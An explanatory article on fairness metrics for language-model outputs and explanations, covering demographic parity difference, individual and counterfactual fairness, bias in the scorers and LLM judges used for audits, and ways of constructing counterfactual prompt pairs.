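# Fairness metrics for generated text and explanations: individual and group counterfactual distances and demographic parity difference

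## Fairness measures for decisions and why text is harder to compare

A fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a system treats people who differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race, age or religion that should have no bearing on the case. Researchers first built such metrics for systems that output a decision or a score, such as a loan approval or a predicted exam grade. Language models instead generate text in response to a prompt. A bank might use one to write a letter justifying a loan refusal, and a shop might use one to tell customers why it recommends a film. Text that justifies a decision or recommendation to its reader is an explanation, even if it does not reflect how the system reached its output. The metrics for explanations and other generated text adapt three older ideas about decisions: demographic parity, individual fairness and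 counterfactual fairness.

### Demographic parity

Suppose 200 people from group *a* and 100 from group *b* apply for a loan, and the lender approves 120 of the first and 45 of the second. The approval rates are 60% and 45%. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when the rates are equal:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the decision, with 1 for approval, and $A$ is the protected attribute. The demographic parity difference (DPD) is the gap between the two sides, 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. An auditor can compute it from the decisions and group memberships, without knowing who would have repaid.

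A gap of 0.15 could arise because the lender used group membership or because the groups differed in something relevant, such as existing debt. Even a gap of zero doesn't establish fairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives three cases in which parity holds but the treatment is unfair. In one, a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but picks weak ones to build a case against hiring from that group later. In another, an advertiser reaches both groups equally but, within one of them, selects people who have no interest in the product. In the third, a recruiter unintentionally overlooks the ablest students of one culture by looking for them in finance, not knowing that they go into engineering. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) observes that hardly anyone considers zero disparity sufficient for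 fairness.

### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing people instead of groups: two applicants who are similar for the purposes of the task should receive similar treatment. A classifier $M$ assigns each person $x$ a probability distribution over outcomes, which for the lender is just a chance of approval. A metric $d(x,y)$ expresses how different two people are with respect to the task. The classifier is fair if, for every pair,

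$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where $D$ is a distance between distributions. With only two outcomes, one standard choice of $D$ is the plain difference between the two chances of approval. Take two applicants whose creditworthiness puts them 0.05 apart. If the lender approves one with probability 0.80 and the other with probability 0.70, the gap of 0.10 breaks the condition; 0.80 and 0.77 would satisfy it.

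What the condition requires depends entirely on the metric $d$. Dwork and colleagues considered obtaining a defensible metric one of the hardest parts of their scheme, and imagined a regulator or a civil rights organisation proposing one in public. The condition also does not guarantee parity. In their loan example, the metric follows credit scores, and nearly all members of a minority fall into the lower-scoring cluster. Treating similar people alike then leaves the minority with worse offers on average. They proved that the condition ensures parity only when the two groups are close under the metric, as measured by the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. This is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

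### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compared each person with the same person in a different group. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different. For an applicant from group *b* with recorded features $x$, this means

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow b}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=b) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=b)$$

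for every outcome $y$, and likewise for applicants from group *a*. The arrow means "set the attribute to", and $U$ stands for background factors that nobody observes and that the model's observed variables do not cause. Both sides condition on the same real applicant.

The calculation needs a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what influences what. The three steps are to infer $U$ from the records, replace the attribute, and recompute everything that depends on the attribute. Suppose the lender looks only at income and approves anyone earning above £40,000, and suppose employers underpay group *b* by £6,000. The lender refuses an applicant from *b* who earns £38,000. The model implies that, as a member of *a*, this person would not have been underpaid, would have earned £44,000 and would have got the loan. The lender therefore fails the test, even though it never saw the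 group label. Changing only the label and leaving the income at £38,000 would not have revealed the problem, because the decision depends only on income.

Kusner and colleagues made the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, the insurer can correct this by including race in the regression rather than omitting it.

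Several numerical measures are based on this definition. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes an unfairness score, the share of people whose decision would flip. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) averages the absolute change in predicted probability. Both measures detect changes that cancel out in a comparison of averages. If switching the attribute turns ten refusals into approvals and ten approvals into refusals among 100 applicants, the approval rate does not change, but the unfairness score is 0.20. Kusner and colleagues had warned that a constraint on the average effect permits strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half.

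Counterfactual measures depend on a causal model, and Kusner and colleagues conceded that data cannot in general refute the model's equations, even data from interventions on every variable. In their main experiment, they predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 American law students, then switched race or sex in a fitted causal model and recomputed the predictions. Switching race changed the predictions, even for a predictor that used neither race nor sex as an input. Switching sex barely changed them, because sex had almost no influence on test scores or earlier grades in the fitted model. A low value can therefore mean that the attribute has little influence in the assumed model, as well as that the predictor is fair.

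Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) argues that counterfactual fairness does not necessarily produce fairness at the group level. Whether it does depends largely on the background factors $U$. If $U$ has the same distribution in both groups, a counterfactually fair decision has the same rate in each, so demographic parity holds, but it may not hold if the distributions differ.

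### The other meaning of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual explanation is different from counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling a refused applicant, for example, that their income was £30,000 and that they would have received the loan at £45,000. Such an explanation identifies a small change in the facts that would alter the decision, whereas counterfactual fairness fixes the change in advance (the protected attribute) and requires the decision to stay the same.

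Counterfactual explanations can provide evidence about fairness. If the smallest change that alters a decision includes the applicant's race, the decision depends on race. But Wachter and colleagues cautioned that an explanation that leaves race unchanged does not prove that the decision is independent of race. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, asked whether counterfactual explanations require larger changes from one group than another, such as a small rise in income for men and a large one for women. The counterfactual distances for generated text take their name from counterfactual fairness.

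### Swapping words in a classifier's input

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, brought the third idea to language. They studied classifiers that estimate how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The test replaces one identity word with another, runs the classifier $f$ on both versions and takes the average gap over all the swapped versions $x'$ of a comment $x$:

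$$\text{gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,|f(x) - f(x')|$$

This is much narrower than Kusner's definition, because it changes only words in the text and leaves everything else the attribute would affect unchanged. It also needs only a list of words, rather than an elaborate causal model.

Garg and colleagues trained models on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tried three remedies. Augmentation adds copies of the comments with the identity words swapped to the training data. Blindness replaces every listed identity word with one neutral token. Logit pairing adds a penalty during training whenever a comment and its swapped copy score differently. The table gives average gaps on non-toxic comments, first for identity words the remedies covered and then for words held back from training. It then gives the scores for the two example sentences.

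| Model | Gap, covered words | Gap, held-back words | "…are gay" | "…are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Logit pairing (strongest) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness reduces the gap to zero, partly by raising the score of a harmless sentence from 0.02 to 0.61. The gap measures only whether the two answers differ, so it can be zero when both are wrong. It is also zero only for the identity words on the list, and for other identity words it is almost as large as the baseline's. Some pairs should get different scores, such as "That's so gay", which is a common insult, and "That's so straight", which is not. Garg and colleagues called this problem asymmetric counterfactuals.

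### What breaks when the output is text

Garg's subtraction works because $f$ returns a number, and always the same number for the same sentence. A language model returns text, which can differ each time the model is given the same prompt.

Everyone agrees that approval is the good outcome of a loan application, but generated text has no such agreed outcome. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) cites recommendation letters that ChatGPT wrote for two invented people, calling Kelly "warm and amiable" and Joseph a "natural leader and role model". Both letters are favourable, so an approval rate would count them as equal, though an employer filling a management post might not. Explanations are also hard to compare, even when they accompany a clear decision. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes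 two applicants who are identical apart from their group and who both get the loan. One explanation dwells on accumulated debt, while the other gives generous credit for income. The demographic parity difference of the decisions is zero, but the applicants learn different things about how the lender sees them.

Chance also makes generated texts harder to compare. Language models usually pick each next word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt produces different texts on different runs. A letter for Kelly may differ from a letter for Joseph because of the name, but two letters for Kelly might differ just as much. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, therefore compared distributions of texts instead of single texts. They had GPT-2 generate 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is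 a baker and 1,000 for an accountant, and found that the continuations about the baker were more positive in sentiment overall.

Two texts can also differ in several ways at once, some of them harmless. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt Kusner's equation to open-ended replies. Their version lets names, pronouns and phrasing vary, but requires a reply's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone to have roughly the same distribution whichever group the prompt names. They noted that no general function exists for extracting these features from a text, so nobody can compute the equation as it stands.

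An auditor therefore has to choose what to look at, and the choice can determine the result. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four groups defined by gender and religion, and counted how often its texts contained stereotyped keywords. The rate exceeded a 5% alarm threshold for every group when the task was to continue a story, but for none when the task was to write a human resources memo.

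### Two routes to a comparison

One way forward is to turn each text back into a number. A scorer, usually written $Q$, is any function, classifier, language model or human rater that takes a text and returns a value such as its sentiment or its length. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *COFFEE*, used a scorer to restate Kusner's condition for explanations of recommendations. For a user $u$ with attribute $a$ and a recommended item $i$, they required

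$$P(Q(Y_{A \leftarrow a}) \mid u, i, a) = P(Q(Y_{A \leftarrow a'}) \mid u, i, a)$$

where $Y$ is the generated explanation and $a'$ is another value of the attribute. The texts themselves may differ as much as they like, provided their scores follow the same distribution. With scores in hand the older group comparison becomes available too, and a DPD for text is the gap between two groups' average scores or rates of favourable scores. The cost is that differences outside the scorer's range disappear. A sentiment scorer could easily rate Kelly's letter and Joseph's letter the same.

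The other way is to measure the distance between the two texts directly, without scoring either one. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents CAFFE, a testing framework that sends a model two prompts differing in a sensitive attribute, computes the semantic similarity of the replies and records a failure when they differ by more than a set threshold. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) measures the distance between two whole lists of replies, one per group, so that variation between runs is not mistaken for a difference between groups. A direct comparison can detect a contrast that nobody thought to score, such as the one between warmth and leadership, but it cannot show which of the two people received the better text.

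Demir and colleagues argued that scoring each text alone mixes bias with the effect of the name itself, and that comparing two texts by sentiment or word overlap cannot distinguish harmless rewording from a difference in substance.

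## Scoring a text: from an explanation to a number

A score reflects only what the scorer measures. The scorer can also make errors, which carry over into any fairness measure based on its scores. The simplest scorers count words.

### Counts and formulas

A word-list scorer looks up each word of a text in a fixed dictionary. For sentiment, it can divide the number of positive words, $n_+$, by the number of all opinion words, positive and negative:

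$$Q_{\text{sentiment}} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

A text with three positive words and one negative word scores 0.75. Anyone can check this by hand, but a plain word count scores "not good" the same as "good". VADER, a common sentiment scorer designed for social media, adds rules for such cases.

Length is the number of words. Feature coverage (FeatCov) is the number of distinct features of an item that an explanation mentions. If a hotel recommendation mentions the pool, the breakfast and then the pool again, its coverage is 2. Wang and colleagues used this scorer in *COFFEE* and checked it against human ratings.

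Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives the number of years of American schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Long sentences and long words raise the grade. Meaning plays no part, so shuffling the words within each sentence leaves the grade unchanged.

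### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on texts that people have labelled estimates the label of a new text. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) lists sentiment, toxicity and regard as qualities that researchers commonly score. Regard is how favourably a text presents a particular person or group, which can differ from the text's overall sentiment. For example, "She was delighted to get away with the theft" has a cheerful tone but presents the woman unfavourably.

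The standard tool for scoring toxicity has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a score between 0 and 1 and closes on 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. They point out that the score does not measure severity, so a text at 0.8 is not twice as toxic as one at 0.4. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so an insult at the end of a long letter would not have affected the score. Its published documentation did not mention this limit.

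Even one classifier's scores can be summarised in several ways. *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness* (Bouchard, 2024) includes both the toxic fraction, which is the share of all replies that are toxic, and the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic reply. If a model answers every prompt 25 times and exactly one reply to each prompt is toxic, the toxic fraction is 0.04 and the toxicity probability is 1.

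### Language-model judges and human raters

A language-model judge is a language model that receives a text and instructions for scoring it. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, had Llama 3.1 70B score other models' answers to loaded questions, such as why women are too dramatic. They prompted the judge, with four worked examples, to classify the answer as biased or unbiased, name the affected group, give the reason, suggest an improvement, explain its reasoning and finally choose a rating from 0 (extremely biased) to 10 (entirely unbiased). A judge can score any quality a prompt can describe, including hedging or faithfulness, but rewording the prompt can change the scores.

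Human raters are slower and more expensive, and they disagree. Researchers usually have several people score each text and take the average. The average can hide a real division, for example if most readers find a phrase polite but members of one group find it patronising.

### Four scores for the same refusal

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to someone who has a secure job, a large debt and one missed payment. It could send either of these explanations:

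> **A.** We appreciate your application and your excellent employment history. Unfortunately, after full consideration of all the information available, we cannot approve it at present.

> **B.** Your debt is too high for your income, and you missed a payment in May. Your job is secure.

The word list in this example counts "appreciate", "excellent" and "secure" as positive and "unfortunately", "debt" and "missed" as negative.

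| Scorer | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (positive share of opinion words) | 0.67 | 0.33 | A |
| Length in words, if longer is better | 24 | 19 | A |
| Features of the applicant's case mentioned | 1 | 4 | B |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade, if easier is better | 15.6 | 1.8 | B |

If the lender sent A to women and B to men, an auditor using sentiment would conclude that the letters favour women, while one using feature coverage would conclude that they favour men, because only B explains why the lender refused the applicant. The lender could close the sentiment gap by adding compliments to B, but the women would still not know the reason. The choice of scorer determines whether "fair" means equally warm, equally informative or equally easy to read.

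Berrayana and colleagues found similar disagreement when they ranked five older models for gender bias using a multiple-choice test, their judge and a sentiment classifier. The judge ranked flan-t5-xl first, and the sentiment classifier ranked it last. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, flan-t5-xl answered "They are competitive", which the judge rated 7 out of 10. A Llama model's longer answer, which cited historical, social and psychological factors, got 5, although both answers accept the premise of the question. The three methods also used different prompts, so differences between the scorers may not explain all of the disagreement.

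### Gaps that come from the scorer

The two texts in a counterfactual pair often contain different names and pronouns. If these words affect the scorer's output, the texts get different scores even when they are otherwise identical. In 2018, Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested about two hundred sentiment systems on the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of template sentences that differ only in a gendered or racial identifier. Several systems consistently gave slightly higher scores to sentences about one gender or race.

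More recent sentiment classifiers have the same problem. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examines 38 Bengali sentiment models. Of these, 61% scored male identities significantly higher and 24% scored female identities higher. The models also differed in which religious and national identities they scored higher, and none of the training datasets was free of bias. An auditor could therefore reverse a finding by choosing a different classifier.

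Toxicity scorers react to identity words too, as Garg and colleagues' baseline model did with "gay". Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. They found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and so could overstate the hostility of a neutral text. The services also missed hatred expressed without slurs or identity words.

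Similarity and quality metrics can also be biased. Sun and colleagues reported social bias in several of them in *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022). In *Watching the Watchers* (2024), Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues tested 11 translation quality metrics on pairs of translations that differed only in grammatical gender. When the English source left a person's gender open, most metrics scored the masculine version higher. When the source made the gender clear, most metrics scored the wrong form higher more often for women than for men. xCOMET XL made 1.8 times as many of these errors for women as for men.

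For language-model judges, the evidence on names and demographic labels is mixed. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six older judge models pairs of texts with invented author labels, then swapped the labels and counted how often the choice changed. Gender labels moved the choice by at most 6 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and ethnicity labels also had small, mixed effects. Age and education mattered more. On creative writing, labelling an author as educated rather than uneducated moved one judge's choices by 74 points. Claude 3 Haiku's choices moved 29 points towards older authors, yet its written reasons never mentioned age, so reading a judge's reasons is a poor way to check it for bias.

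Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested three newer judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. He gave them four of his own documents under six filenames and collected 152 marks for each combination, 10,944 in all. On a scale from 0 to 10, a filename containing the name Chen scored between 0.00 and 0.05 points lower on average than one containing Sergey. For Gemini, larger effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the average. Chen gained 0.24 points on an exam answer and lost 0.35 on a book extract. Single Gemini marks for the same document and filename varied by about half a point either way, so one mark per version would not have been enough to detect these effects reliably. The experiment used only one name of each kind, so it cannot distinguish a reaction to ethnicity from a reaction to those particular names.

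### Unequal accuracy

A scorer can also create a gap between groups when the texts contain no identity words, if it is less accurate on one group's writing. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 million posts from a platform where users label their own mood. Dictionaries, trained classifiers and language models all made more errors on men's posts than on women's. The researchers sent no posts to outside services, to protect users' privacy, so the result may not extend to large commercial models.

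They also calculated how large a false difference this can produce. Suppose the same share of women and men express sadness, and a classifier misses a share $e$ of the women's sad posts and $e + \Delta$ of the men's. Women will then appear sadder than men by a factor of

$$\hat{k} = \frac{1-e}{1-(e+\Delta)} - 1$$

If the classifier misses 20% of the women's sad posts and 30% of the men's, women appear 14% more likely to be sad. Such false differences exceeded 10% for 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood, and the largest was 50%.

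Dialect causes similar errors. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares six open models' sentiment labels for tweets in African American English with their labels for Standard American English translations of the same tweets. The labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. Some of these differences came from instability, because two of the models often changed their label even between two African American English versions of a tweet. When the researchers kept only tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into Standard American English and back, the labels for the two dialects still differed for 13% to 48% of the pairs.

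In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a comparable weakness in reward models, which score replies during the training of language models. The reward models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for texts in African American Language than in White Mainstream English. Such errors could affect an audit of explanations if the system adapts its style to the reader.

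### Gaps that the scorer hides

A low gap can mean that the scorer did not detect the relevant difference. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* gives an example with BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts by comparing numerical representations of their words. One piece of career advice recommended a master's degree in computer science, and another recommended a degree in engineering management. BERTScore gave them a similarity score of 0.95, even though the first directed the reader towards technical training and the second towards leadership.

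Word lists can miss differences in how a text presents people. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a word-list score for gendered language was identical across demographic groups, while two context-aware scores were higher for minority groups. The context-aware scores come from language models that may themselves be biased, so the disagreement does not show which score is right.

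Features that have little to do with quality can affect a judge's scores. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists several, including length, a polite tone and references to authorities, even invented ones. A judge with the first two biases might prefer letter A above for its length and politeness, despite its lack of reasons.

Bias in the scorer can also cancel bias in the system. If a system writes warmer letters to women and the scorer gives lower scores to texts with female names, the measured gap may be zero.

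### Language-model judges and noisy text

Ryu, Lee and colleagues tested whether typing errors affect a judge's verdict on bias in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (September 2026). They started with 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype. For example, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The judge decided whether each response picked the first person, the second or neither. The researchers treated "neither" as a neutral verdict and a choice of either person as a biased one.

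They then added typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation, colloquial particles or a combination of these, at five levels of intensity, and asked the judge again. The table shows the results with typos in about 30% of words, the level they considered closest to real user text.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
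| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

The typos made Llama switch from neutral to biased far more often than from biased to neutral. For GPT-5.4, the counts of the two kinds of change were too close to distinguish from an even split. Combining typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation raised Llama's neutral-to-biased changes to 288. Across the four judges, this combination produced 102 such changes on questions about religion and 39 on questions about gender.

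The 3,822 responses came from only 42 question templates, but for Llama the imbalance appeared in 41 of them. The experiment measured whether verdicts were stable and did not test whether they were correct. Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the newly chosen person was the one the stereotype targets, and no human readers confirmed that the altered texts kept their meaning.

If one group's texts contain more typos, a judge that is sensitive to typos could score them as more biased for that reason alone. This is mainly a risk for human-written texts, because machine-written explanations rarely contain typos.

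### Checks on a scorer

The first check is agreement with human raters on the quality being scored. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats the raters' agreement with one another as the practical ceiling for this agreement. GPT-5.4-mini, the judge in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), came close to that ceiling on a sentence-completion task. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.84 for the type of response and 0.79 for whether it contained a stereotype, compared with 0.87 between the two humans.

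Agreement between judges can't replace a comparison with human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, but at only 0.275 and 0.340 with human ratings. The models could share an error that comparing their scores would never reveal.

Validating a judge on one quality does not validate it for another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations between judge and human scores on single texts ranging from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model. A judge may therefore be reliable enough to compare the averages of two groups but not two individual letters.

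The second check repeats the comparison with human raters separately for each group. An auditor needs to compare the average difference between judge and human marks across the groups, because correlation can miss a bias against one of them. Suppose human raters give three texts from each group the marks 6, 7 and 8, and the judge gives 6, 7 and 8 to group *a* but 5, 6 and 7 to group *b*. The correlation is perfect within both groups, yet the judge's marks introduce a one-point gap between them.

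Human ratings may themselves be biased. In a separate dataset of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, Smirnov and colleagues found that 27.8% of annotators' emotion labels were wrong for men's texts and 23.6% for women's. A classifier that reproduced those labels would agree perfectly with the annotators but still be less accurate for men. Comparing the labels with the writers' own accounts of what they felt, where available, can expose this error.

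The third check uses texts that differ only in identity words. An auditor takes a set of explanations, swaps the names and pronouns, and scores both versions, several times each if the scorer is a language model. Unless the swap changes the meaning, any consistent difference comes from the scorer. The auditor should look at the difference for each text as well as the average, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. Popov's two largest name effects for Gemini, for example, had opposite signs.

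All the texts in a comparison also need scores from the same version of the scorer. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts after Jigsaw had retrained Perspective API without notice, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The update also altered the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although the models' texts had not changed.

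## Changing the protected attribute and holding the rest fixed

A counterfactual pair consists of two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, together with the texts a system generates from them. It lets an auditor compare what the system wrote for a person with what it would have written if that person's protected attribute were different. The auditor usually starts with one real input, such as a loan application from a woman, and has to construct the other. Most auditors do this by editing the prompt, though in some systems they can instead change numbers inside the model.

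### Editing the prompt

The easiest method is a template with a slot, such as "Explain to the ___ applicant why we refused the loan". The auditor fills the slot with "Black" and then with "White", or with two different names, and can produce thousands of pairs. In a longer document, a script can swap every gendered word. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did this with descriptions of medical cases in *Compared to What?*, replacing "male" with "female" and swapping the other gender terms.

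An auditor can also state the attribute outright by adding a line such as "Applicant's gender: female". This leaves the rest of the document untouched, but the added line may itself suggest that gender matters to the task. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) preferred implicit cues because job seekers are unlikely to volunteer their gender. In their prompts, they listed ten items from a user's history and asked for five job or news titles that might suit "this user". They then replaced "this user" with a pronoun, or with a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen".

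Roles were much stronger cues than pronouns. For each cue, Rotar and colleagues measured how much the recommendations overlapped with those for "this user", then subtracted the lowest average overlap from the highest. With the ordinary prompt for jobs, the difference across three small models was 0.06 to 0.11 for pronouns and 0.35 to 0.57 for roles. Being a college student affects which jobs suit someone, so changing the role changes more than just the protected attribute, and the larger difference for roles doesn't show that the models were more biased about age than about gender.

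Implicit cues can also appear in the person's own message. An auditor can change "my husband and I want to buy a flat" to "my wife and I want to buy a flat", or rewrite the message in another dialect. However, a writer who mentions a husband could be a woman or a gay man, and changing the dialect alters many words at once. Chat services may also store a user's name and supply it to the model with each conversation. An auditor can then change only the stored name and leave the message unchanged, as OpenAI did in a study of ChatGPT.

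### Switching a learned attribute vector

Some systems that explain recommendations receive only a user number and an item number, with no description of the user. Each number stands for a vector, a list of several hundred values that training adjusts until the model can reproduce the user's reviews. The user's vector may contain traces of gender, because men and women write somewhat different reviews. But no single part of the vector represents gender, so an auditor cannot change gender and hold the rest fixed.

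Wang and colleagues solved this problem by splitting the user's vector into two parts:

$$\mathbf{r}_u^a = [\mathbf{r}_a, \mathbf{r}_u]$$

Users with the same value of the protected attribute share one attribute vector $\mathbf{r}_a$, so all male users have the same one. Each user has their own preference vector $\mathbf{r}_u$. To construct the counterfactual version of a male user, the auditor replaces the male attribute vector with the female one, keeps his preference vector and the item fixed, and generates a new explanation.

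Splitting the vector does not by itself keep gender out of the preference part. If traces of gender remain there, the switch is incomplete, and the model receives a female attribute vector alongside preferences that still identify the user as a man. Wang and colleagues therefore added an adversarial classifier, $D$, which receives only the preference vector and estimates the probability of each gender. The generator's training minimises

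$$\mathcal{L}_{gen} + \lambda_D \log D(\mathbf{r}_u, a)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{gen}$ measures how badly the model reproduces the real reviews, and $D(\mathbf{r}_u, a)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the user's actual gender. The generator learns to write good explanations from preference vectors that reveal little about gender. The classifier then trains on the new vectors to detect any remaining traces of gender, and the two alternate until neither changes much. The aim is to disentangle the attribute from everything else about the user, with a separate vector for each.

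A classifier may fail to detect gender only because it is too weak. Wang and colleagues also set the weight $\lambda_D$ to 0.5 for video games and restaurants but to 0 for films, so nothing pushed gender out of the preference vectors in the film model. As evidence that the separation worked, they reported that switching the attribute vector in the games model changed the number of features mentioned by more than one for over 92% of users. This shows that the attribute vector affects the text, but not that the preference vector is free of gender. Training a new classifier to predict gender from the finished preference vectors would test this more directly.

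Successful disentanglement may also cause switching the attribute vector to change a user's apparent tastes. If men review more shooting games, then a taste for shooting games is evidence of gender, so adversarial training moves it out of the preference vector and into the attribute vector. Amazon's data contained no genders, so Wang and colleagues used a program to guess them from users' names and discarded the users it could not classify. The female vector therefore represents the reviews of people whose names the program classified as female.

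The counterfactual $Y_{A \leftarrow a'}$, the explanation after setting the attribute $A$ to another value $a'$, is undefined for a model with no attribute vector to set. Replacing a man's entire vector with a woman's would produce an explanation for a different person with different tastes. Wang and colleagues therefore reported no automatic counterfactual scores for the original recommendation model, or for a version that used an adversary to remove gender without storing it elsewhere. They could still compute the demographic parity difference for both, because it doesn't require changing anyone's attribute.

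### Changing what the attribute would have caused

A bare swap changes only the attribute. A propagated swap also changes whatever the attribute would have affected, such as the income of the underpaid loan applicant described earlier.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* experiments with both kinds. The tasks were to predict infection from records of children with a possible urinary infection, and reoffending from records of defendants in Florida. For the bare set, the researchers changed only the recorded race. For the propagated set, they gave each record to a small language model, Llama 3 8B, and asked what it would have contained if the person's race had been different. The prompt told the model to change only features with a plausible causal link to race and to avoid stereotypes. A defendant with five earlier offences keeps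 all five in the bare set, but in the propagated set the model might lower the number if heavier policing had plausibly raised it.

The researchers then estimated from the data which features influence which others, and discarded any generated record that broke those relationships. This removed 32% of the infection records and 23% of the defendant records, leaving 271 and 2,853 pairs respectively. The filter's accuracy depends on that estimate, which assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes. The linearity assumption does not fit the infection data well, because every predictor there has just two values.

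They used each set to work out a correction to the prediction model's internal activations that should weaken the influence of race, and tested every correction on both datasets. They measured the average absolute change in predicted probability when race changes.

| Source of the correction | Change in the effect of race (four tests) | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bare swaps | Fell by 0.089 to 0.154 in three, rose by 0.165 in one | 5.5 percentage points |
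| Propagated swaps | Fell by 0.018 to 0.088 in all four | 2.0 percentage points |

The researchers suggest that bare swaps create unrealistic records, and that part of the correction therefore reflects this lack of realism and not race. The experiment can't confirm this, because the propagated sets were also filtered and differed in size. It also used tables with six or seven columns. Propagating a change of race through a covering letter would require someone to decide what happens to the applicant's school, neighbourhood, career and writing style, and each decision would affect the measured difference.

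### Names as mixed signals

A name conveys more than one attribute, so swapping it can change more than the protected one. Agnes sounds older than Chloe, and some names suggest a rich or a poor family. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) gives the example of a prosecutor who receives an arrest file containing only a name, DeShawn or Connor. The prosecutor may infer the person's race, neighbourhood and length of criminal record from the name. If changing the name doesn't change the race that the prosecutor perceives, any difference in the decision is not an effect of race.

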